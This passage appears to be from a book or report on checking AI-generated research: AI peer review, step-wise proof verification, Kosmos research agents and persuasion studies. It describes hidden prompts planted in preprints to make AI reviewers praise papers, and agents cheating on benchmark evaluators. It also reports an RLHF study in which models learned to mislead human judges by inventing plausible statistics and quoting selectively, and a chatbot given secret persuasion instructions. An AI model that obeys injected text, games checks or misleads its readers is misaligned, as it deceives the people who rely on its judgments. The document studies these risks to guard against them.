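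Evaluators with such flaws are still common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 benchmark tasks for AI agents and found that leading models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of them (16%).

Sakana's correction was quick mainly because it had published its kernels and outsiders could run them. Other researchers can still use the archive, with some care. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest Sakana kernel that neither appeared to cheat nor simply called the standard software.

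Outsiders can check AlphaEvolve's mathematical results just as easily, because Google DeepMind published the constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. But nobody outside Google can repeat the measurement behind the 0.7% of computing capacity, because it depends on Google's own machines and workloads. Google has good reason to get that number right for its own use, but Sakana also had good reason to get its numbers right and still published wrong ones.

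## Language models as reviewers of papers and proofs

A computer can count the points in a cap set or time a program, but most of what researchers write has no exact test. For example, no program can prove that a psychology paper's conclusion follows from its data. When people can't read all of this work, they often have a language model judge it. The model reads prose, so wording that a proof checker would ignore can again affect the verdict. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle designs assumed a scorer that nobody could manipulate, but by the summer of 2025 some scientists were already trying to manipulate language-model reviewers.

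### Hidden instructions in preprints

In July 2025 reporters for *Nikkei Asia* found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) containing instructions hidden from human readers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The instructions were for any AI reading the paper to review it favorably. Most of the papers were in computer science, and iAfrica reports that they came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and Columbia University in the United States.

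A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though conferences forbid it. This is a weak defense, because an instruction to praise the paper gets the author a better review without exposing the lazy reviewer.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction in a statement that month. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, hidden text meant to win a favorable review is scientific misconduct, while hidden text meant to detect AI use is acceptable. ICML had banned its reviewers from writing reviews with AI, but it said the ban did not excuse the misconduct, just as a ban on reviewers taking bribes does not excuse offering one. The organizers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted, and let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked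 their travel.

Other conferences were stricter. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for containing such an instruction, although its rules hadn't explicitly forbidden it. The author had added the instruction without asking the co-authors.

Seventeen is a very small number of papers, and the reports don't show that any of them got a better review as a result. *Nature* noted at the time that nobody knew how often AI reviewers follow the instructions in such text, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*.

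In 2026, ICML assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that let them use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organizers put hidden text in every submission so that a review copied from a chatbot would contain telltale phrases. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that they caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

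The trap worked because most leading models usually followed the hidden text, as the organizers had found in their own tests. Adding a phrase to a review is a much smaller change than altering its verdict, so this doesn't show how often hidden text could get an author a good score. But a model that follows instructions in the document it is reviewing has a basic weakness that a proof checker reading an exported file doesn't have.

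NeurIPS, another large AI conference, set similar traps in 2026. One reviewer, Sören Auer, told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). The organizers have been telling reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalize the papers.

These traps catch only careless users. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 1,486 ICML reviewers. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. ICML also assigned the two policies at random for some papers and reviewers. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

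### An official AI review for every paper

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all the AI reviews in under a day for less than $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticized and revised its own draft.

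AAAI didn't let the AI give scores or recommend a decision, so people still decided which papers to accept, but the reviews could influence them. In a survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. Nearly half thought it had caught problems a person would have struggled to find, and about as many thought it had missed points a person would have caught. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

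Conference policies generally keep people responsible. ICML's *LLM Policy* lists human assessment as a crucial part of reviewing to retain. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for whatever it writes. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, describe a pilot on similar terms for a conference on human-computer interaction. In all of these, the AI reviewer advises the gatekeeper. This limits the damage if an author fools the AI, but it also gives the author a way to influence the decision through a person, because a committee member may trust a fluent AI review without knowing what influenced it.

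### Agreement with human reviewers

Human reviewers set a fairly low standard for agreement. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers separately, and their average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58, as *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) notes. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

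*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested models from eight families on 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But a panel of all eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and it missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses people had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'.

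When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Nine models also acted as the official who makes the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 5.8% of papers when they read human reviews, and on 11.2% when they read AI reviews. The AI reviews they relied on had the same gaps, so their agreement would probably reassure an observer more than it should. The conference's decision may sometimes have been the mistaken one, and the count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the AI reviewers noticed.

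An AI reviewer's verdict can depend more on the choice of model than on the paper. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Gemini Flash rated 96% of them "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku rated only 7% that highly. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Anyone who can choose the reviewer after seeing a few verdicts therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

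Presentation also affects these judges. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that giving models a paper's figures as well as its text slightly raised the scores they gave and made them worse at finding errors. The models also described figures they had never received.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the most favorable evidence. It compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, covering 124 papers. The AI reviews did better on every measure and had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. Another language model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging, but former journal editors who compared a sample also preferred the AI reviews. This result is compatible with Mueller's, because a thorough list of comments helps an author improve a paper even if it omits something,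 whereas a gatekeeper has to catch the one flaw that matters, even when the author would rather hide it.

### Checking one step at a time

Language models find more flaws when given a narrower task. In early work cited by *FLAWS* (2025), Liu and Shah found that models were poor at noticing flaws when asked to review a whole paper but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. AAAI's five-stage system caught 64% of 783 errors that its designers had planted in papers, compared with 43% for a model given a single request for a review.

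Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, go much further with a system that checks solutions to problems that people haven't translated into Lean. One model solves the problem in ordinary prose. A second rewrites the solution as a series of states, each a short list of what the argument has established so far. Every move from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. Other models then check whether each move's justification accounts for everything that changed.

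Suppose the problem is to find every number x for which x² = 3x, and the solution reads, "Dividing both sides by x, we clearly get x = 3." The sentence is easy to accept, but it misses x = 0. In Theoria's format, the first state contains x² = 3x, the next contains x = 3, and the justification is "computation: divide by x". Dividing by x is allowed only if x isn't zero, and the first state doesn't include that condition. To repair the step, the rewriting model would have to add "x ≠ 0" as a separate step with its own justification, but no valid justification exists.

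If any step fails, the system tries a limited number of repairs and then declines to certify the answer. A judge that assesses the whole solution at once can let 19 elegant steps make up for a doubtful one. It also sees the solver's tone, confidence and words such as "clearly", most of which the rewriting removes. Theoria's judges see the rest of the rewritten proof for context, but they answer a question about one change. To get a bad argument certified, its author would have to mislead the judges at the step where the argument fails.

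This strictness can make correct proofs fail. If judges wrongly rejected just 2% of sound steps, a correct 20-step proof would pass only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. Theoria therefore has a filter that can overrule a rejection if every objection in it is pedantic. It can also rescue a step by adding a standard convention as an explicit assumption. Both are sensible, but they rely on a language model to judge whether an objection matters, so persuasive wording could again affect the result.

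Saldivar and Slivinski tested the system on a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions from many fields. It certified 105 of 185 answers, and 96 of those (91.4%) matched the answer key. The solver alone was right on 83.8% of all 185. Some of the nine mismatches may be errors in the answer key, since a panel of four AI judges clearly supported the key's answer in only one case.

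Simple judges that scored each answer as a whole did just as well on this test. Two models gave every answer a confidence score, and of the 105 answers each scored highest, 92.4% and 93.3% were correct. Checking each step did better when the proofs contained planted errors.

### Ninety-five corrupted proofs

For this second test, Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs in 15 subjects, from algebra to economics, with one deliberate error in each. GPT-5.5 judged every proof twice, once step by step and once as a whole, with web search available both times.

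| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by one overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Nearly all of the difference comes from hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. A wrong sum is visible in either format, but an unstated assumption is easy to miss in prose. When each state has to list everything it relies on, the assumption either appears without a justification or is noticeably missing. Persuasive writing hides this kind of error best, so the result is good evidence that the format leaves less room for rhetoric.

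It is weaker evidence about a hostile generator because, as Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge, nobody designed these proofs to fool Theoria's particular judges. The format also can't expose an argument that reasons correctly from a misreading of the problem, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least". A separate judge compares the first state with the problem, but it can miss a subtle misreading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) likewise begins with a separate check of whether a submission proves the required statement. Buzzard's first question about Lean code is the same, but here a language model answers it.

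A follow-up by Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, had less encouraging results. It tested Theoria with weaker models that anyone can download, using 100 hard science questions three times each. Theoria certified 35% of the attempts, and 87.6% of those had the right answer. Drawing eight answers from the solver and keeping those with enough agreement gave 82.9% accuracy at the same coverage, a difference well within chance. Of the answers certified without any added convention, 52 of 54 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not explain the gap, but steps that passed only with an added convention deserve a closer look.

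A correct answer can also come with a bad argument. When Gupta and colleagues showed the certified arguments to an outside AI auditor without the answer key, it rejected 25 of 105 even though their answers were correct. Depending on how they counted, auditors accepted only 61% to 68% of the arguments. No person or proof checker checked the rejections, so some may be mistakes. But if the rejections were right, someone could learn faulty reasoning from a certified argument, just as a mathematician could borrow a false lemma from a paper whose main theorem Lean has checked.

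### Testing, resetting and combining the judges

Language models can be persuaded much as people can. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that standard persuasion techniques raised three models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations. Replacing a human judge with a model therefore still leaves a gatekeeper that can be persuaded, although a model has some practical advantages in the job.

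Operators can test a language model reviewer thousands of times before relying on it. They can plant errors, count how many it misses, and change its instructions until it does better, which nobody could do with a human gatekeeper. In AAAI's tests, for example, its review system caught 76% of planted errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. However, these tests cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant.

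If the generator can submit many versions of a bad argument, one may pass by luck. A pipeline that keeps whatever the judge accepts will then find persuasive wording by selection, much as Sakana's pipeline found flaws in a numerical test. This can happen even if the generator doesn't understand persuasion. Operators can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and keeping the judge's exact instructions private.

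Operators can also reset the judge after every case. Unlike a gatekeeper in the AI-box games, a model that starts afresh each time can't be worn down or befriended. It also has no record of the same generator's earlier attempts to trick it, so the operators need to keep one.

Combining judges helps when they make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when systems are pooled. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is worrying because omission is one of the easiest ways to mislead a reader without saying anything false. Theoria and the two overall judges also failed on different problems. Requiring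 all three to agree raised precision to 97% but left only 67 certified answers.

Copies of one model add much less. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that averaging several ratings from a small, older model reduced the random noise but left the model just as lenient. The general effect is easy to calculate. If the errors of n equally good judges all have correlation r with each other, averaging their scores is worth

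n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r = 0.3, eight judges are worth 8 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.6. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of them is worth more than 3.4.

The formula describes ordinary mistakes, and deliberate persuasion is worse. Separately written proof checkers made an attack on the Riemann proof harder because it would have needed a flaw in each, but whatever fools one copy of a model will probably fool the rest. Someone who talks a human reviewer into accepting a bad paper has to start again with the next reviewer, but if a hundred conferences rely on the same model, an argument that works at one will probably work at all. Using models from different companies helps, but less than it seems to. Mueller's eight models came from different families, and none of six remedies, including more variety among the models, both restored independent judgment and improved the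 panel's scores.

Agreement among AI reviewers can't reveal what they all miss. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes an imaginary conference where three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 submissions and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer missed, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. Each of these two therefore found 6 of the other's 36, or one in six. If each also found one in six of all the papers worth accepting that the third reviewer missed, there were about 216 such papers, and all three reviewers missed 150 of them. The number is higher still if the reviewers tend to miss the same papers. Human experts would be needed to confirm those misses. If they read 192 of the 800 submissions that the AI reviewers had passed over, they could expect to find at least 36 worth accepting.

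## Research reports written by AI agents and acted on by scientists

When a laboratory asks its own AI agent to analyze a dataset, the report goes straight to the scientists who will decide what to do next, without the review a paper usually gets before other people act on it. No verifier checks the report, because no program can reliably tell whether its conclusions are true, new and important, so the scientists have to find the errors themselves. In reports by one such agent, Kosmos, outside experts found that the calculations were usually right but the interpretations often weren't.

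### How Kosmos writes a report

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out why cooling protects a mouse's brain from injury. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours:

1. It hands out up to ten tasks to copies of two agents. One agent writes and runs code to analyze the data, and the other searches for papers and reads them.
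2. It adds summaries of their results to a shared store called the world model.
3. It uses the world model to choose the next tasks, and the cycle starts again.
4. Once it judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Every statement links either to a paper or to a notebook containing the code behind it.

An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. A person would need about four months to do the same, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. But that person would also learn where the evidence was weak, whereas a Kosmos user starts with the finished text.

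In the cooling study, Kosmos found that the mice's brain cells seemed to be recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, to save energy. Scientists had already reached the same conclusion in work they hadn't yet published, and the two sets of estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical. Kosmos also concluded that the cells weren't making new nucleotides. As Mitchener and colleagues point out, the data can't settle that, because they show only how much of each substance was present at one moment. The cells could have been making new nucleotides and using them up at the same time.

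### Accuracy by type of statement

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative, and asked outside experts whether the evidence supported each one. The experts analyzed the data themselves or searched the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
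|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Nineteen interpretations are too few to give a precise figure, and the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 77%. But the gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably real.

One refuted data statement reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the mice kept warm. The expert found that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some mice, and the real correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance. A mistake like this is easy to find once someone repeats the calculation.

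It is harder to say exactly what is wrong with the refuted interpretations. In one type of membrane fat, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of the total in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift" and presented it as a way for cells to adapt to cold. But untreated mice, at 30.6%, didn't differ clearly from either group. The expert doubted that such a small change meant anything, although the numbers in the statement were right and the word "modest" made it sound careful.

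The test of interpretations was also fairly lenient. Experts assumed that the facts in the report were correct and judged only whether the conclusion was reasonable, but a reader needs both to be true. If errors in the two are independent, a conclusion that rests on one data result is sound with probability 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. Given the 57.9% figure, readers shouldn't assume that Kosmos's conclusions are as reliable as its calculations. The figure doesn't show that Kosmos interprets data worse than a typical scientist, since people also read too much into small differences.

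### From an interpretation to the next experiment

A laboratory usually chooses its next experiment based on what it thinks a result means. In another run, Kosmos studied aging neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first brain regions that Alzheimer's disease damages. It found that genes for enzymes called flippases became less active with age. Flippases keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When that fat appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos proposed that the region loses its neurons this way.

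A scientist who accepts only the measurement might look for the same pattern in more brains, while one who also accepts the explanation might spend two years on a drug that restores flippases. If interpretation is the least reliable part of a report, the most expensive decisions depend on it.

A bad interpretation can also do damage before anyone reads it. Kosmos chooses the tasks for each cycle from its summaries of earlier cycles, and in the version described, users can't step in between them. A mistaken explanation in the third cycle could shape the next 17. Every later calculation might be correct but irrelevant to any useful question, and the accuracy figures wouldn't show this. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses, and that it tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

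They argue that its main value lies in exploring widely enough to find true and interesting things, even if it is sometimes wrong. This is a good defense when a laboratory can test an idea in an afternoon, but a weaker one when the test takes two years or there are too many claims to test. A typical run produces three or four stories, each containing about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five claims in each story would be wrong. With the same mix of statements as in the table, a run would include around 47 claims about the data, and if each took two hours to repeat, checking them all would take more than two weeks.

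### Work delegated to agents at OpenAI

Some AI companies already delegate research on this scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by mid-August the company's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes new figures the company published in November. Average daily runtime had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher. Agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

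Agents' success rate depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved code for running finished models.

A researcher who supervises 5.7 workdays of agent activity each day has at most 84 minutes to check each eight hours of it, even with no other work. Much of that activity probably produces little that needs reading, but researchers told OpenAI they were getting "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment.

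AI models also help produce the figures that people use to decide how much work to delegate to them. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Anthropic used ratings from its model Claude to help estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

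People at OpenAI still choose which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and in the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The agents' influence on major decisions therefore depends largely on what their human supervisors read and believe.

### Training on human approval

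An AI can mislead its readers without intending to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* how ordinary training can produce misleading answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. The hope is that answers people approve of will also be correct.

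The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, read a long passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about it was right. They also saw the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

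The table gives the share of wrong answers that people approved.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval from people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often, so approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and readers approve 80% of those. At the false approval rates in the first row (41% before training and 65% after), an approved answer is right 66% of the time before training (80 out of 121) and 55% of the time afterwards (80 out of 145).

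The readers were making an effort. The students, for example, spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the later answers were harder to fault. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model stayed consistent. It also invented plausible statistics and quoted the passage selectively.

The programming result matters most for automated verifiers, because the reward in that task came from a computer that ran two simple tests on each program, not from people. Students checking a program by hand also tended to write a few simple tests, so when the model learned to write wrong programs that passed the computer's tests, those programs often passed the students' tests too. The programs also became more tangled, which made students rely more on testing and less on reading. Training on an automatic score can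 therefore teach a model to fool people if the verifier and the people miss the same errors.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the model improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. That remedy requires knowing the right answers, which is rarely possible in research. A method that examines the model's internals had detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these models, which nobody had tried to make misleading.

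This experiment is old for AI research, and it used small models and hurried readers who weren't specialists. A scientist studying a report on her own data has more time and knows much more. But Mitchener and colleagues hope that further training will bring Kosmos's "scientific taste" closer to that of experts. If that training rewarded interpretations that experts approved, Kosmos might learn to write interpretations they like without being right more often. Rewarding interpretations that later experiments confirm would be safer, though confirmation might take years.

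More recent experiments, such as Fan, Zhang and Yuan's on persuasive explanations, also suggest that readers' impressions are a poor guide. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports that participants found a model more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would help less with Kosmos's report on membrane fats, because the measurements there were accurate.

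A report can also persuade through the number of claims it makes, which seems to have given AI its advantage over skilled persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A research report with 25 referenced claims has the same advantage even if no one is trying to persuade.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most reassuring evidence comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other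 participants kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote among participants on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

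The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade people. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so missed opportunities don't fully explain the difference. Passing remarks in two or three conversations over two months are probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it had time to fade.

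An agent that slants a technical report doesn't face the covert chatbot's main obstacle, which was having to wait for the right subject to come up. A scientist who asks an agent to explain a dataset wants to know what the agent thinks and will read about the dataset, often several times.

Another test in the same experiment is a closer match. Before the main part began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favorably to some and in a balanced way to others. The slant had much more effect when people had come to discuss the subject. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

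Even that figure doesn't transfer directly to laboratories. Participants were giving opinions about a familiar subject, while a scientist reading about flippases may have no opinion yet and so less reason to resist a wrong explanation. But scientists can check a factual claim against data, and they have a professional interest in finding mistakes. The size of an average shift also matters less in a laboratory than across an electorate, where one point is a small change, because a report that slightly favors one of two equally good experiments may decide what a research group does for the next year.

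In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world, and sees this as a clue to whether AI's progress on checkable tasks will extend to fuzzy ones such as research. This is a fair warning against assuming that an AI that wins debates can control its readers. But a research agent has its reader's attention from the start, whereas political persuasion has to compete for the attention of people who would rather talk about something else.

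### Correct answers marked wrong

Scientists could avoid being misled by an AI's write-ups by looking only at scores, but an experiment in theoretical physics shows what they would lose by not reading the write-ups.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research problems from experts who had solved them but not published the answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The answers were numbers, or lists of numbers, that an AI could hardly guess, so grading was simple. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of about $2.30.

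Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong for not matching the experts' solutions. When the graders looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

If the graders had trusted the answer key, they would have recorded correct answers as failures, and the experts would have kept their mistakes. A score-only pipeline with such a key would have discarded the answers people could have learned from. However, re-examining disagreements can't reveal a mistake that Astra and the expert share.

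Believing the AI also becomes more reasonable as its record improves. Suppose an AI gets 2% of such problems wrong, an expert gets 6% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right about three times out of four. The expert should therefore read the AI's argument with an open mind. But an open mind also makes the expert easier to mislead, so the expert should look for the step where the two calculations diverge instead of deferring to the better record.

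Reading a report's argument matters even when its numbers agree. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid.

The physicists also reported a weakness much like the one in Kosmos. Chandra and colleagues write that agents are excellent at calculating but don't share physicists' taste in problems, and that when asked for new problems, they dwell on details a person might find uninteresting. They base this on experience and conversations, not measurements. If they are right, it may make sense to trust an agent more than an expert to do a calculation, but much less to suggest what to calculate next.

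### Writing, citing and repeating

People can write the summary themselves, using only results they have checked. This removes the agent's phrasing, including words like "coherent" that make a weak result sound stronger. Mitchener and colleagues did part of this in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They had Kosmos write reports after 8 and 35 cycles, wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, and had Kosmos produce a final version from those. They preferred the earlier report because its discoveries formed "a more cohesive narrative". Cohesion makes a report easier to follow but no more likely to be true, and human editors can introduce their own slant.

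A human summary also doesn't change which results the agent chose to report. If a run produces 20 sound results and the agent reports four, it can choose among 4,845 selections, or about 12 bits. A person who checks and rewrites all four may never learn of the other 16. People can reduce this influence by deciding before the run which comparisons the agent must report, even if it finds nothing. This is harder in exploratory work, where nobody knows in advance what will turn up.

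Kosmos already gives a source for every claim, which makes errors much quicker to trace if readers follow the links. Sources help least with conclusions that go beyond the data, where Kosmos is weakest. For example, a notebook can show that polyunsaturated fats rose from 30.0% to 31.0%, but it can't show that the rise helps cells survive the cold.

Citations can also mislead. OpenAI has warned that its earlier model GPT-5 sometimes invented plausible references, mechanisms and proofs. A reader can easily detect an invented paper by searching for it, but the misuse of a real paper is harder to spot. In the physics test, two of the weaker agents took formulas from the right paper on black holes but did not adapt them from five dimensions to four. A reader who checked the citation would find those formulas in a respectable paper.

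Repeating the analysis before acting on it gives stronger protection, but the errors this can reveal depend on who repeats it and with which data. In the Alzheimer's study, Kosmos claimed that the levels of a group of proteins began to fall 3.47 times faster at a particular stage of the disease process. Mitchener and colleagues gave the claim and the same dataset to Edison's data analysis agent five times, and all five runs strongly supported it. This makes a random error unlikely, but copies of one agent can share a mistake, just as copies of one AI reviewer can, and each had been told the result it was testing. It would be fairer to ask the agent where, if anywhere, the decline changes speed.

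An expert who writes separate code can catch errors that the agent's copies would share, such as misreading a file. For example, scientists in a study of solar cells noticed that Kosmos had miscalculated a measure of performance. They later instructed it to use the figures in their own summary table whenever its calculations differed from them.

New data can test whether a pattern exists outside the original sample, which recalculation cannot do. Mitchener and colleagues found that flippases also declined in aging neurons in another group's mouse data, though by less, and they found a similar trend in human brains. The smaller effect may reflect a difference in how the two groups measured gene activity. These checks support the pattern, but showing that losing flippases causes immune cells to remove the neurons would require changing flippase activity and seeing what happens to the cells.

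Doing all of this for every claim in a report would be wasteful, because most claims will never affect a decision. A laboratory can leave those unchecked as long as nobody later cites them as established. But before it spends two years on a flippase drug, it should have someone who hasn't read Kosmos's explanation analyze new data. It should then run the cheapest experiment that could prove the explanation wrong.
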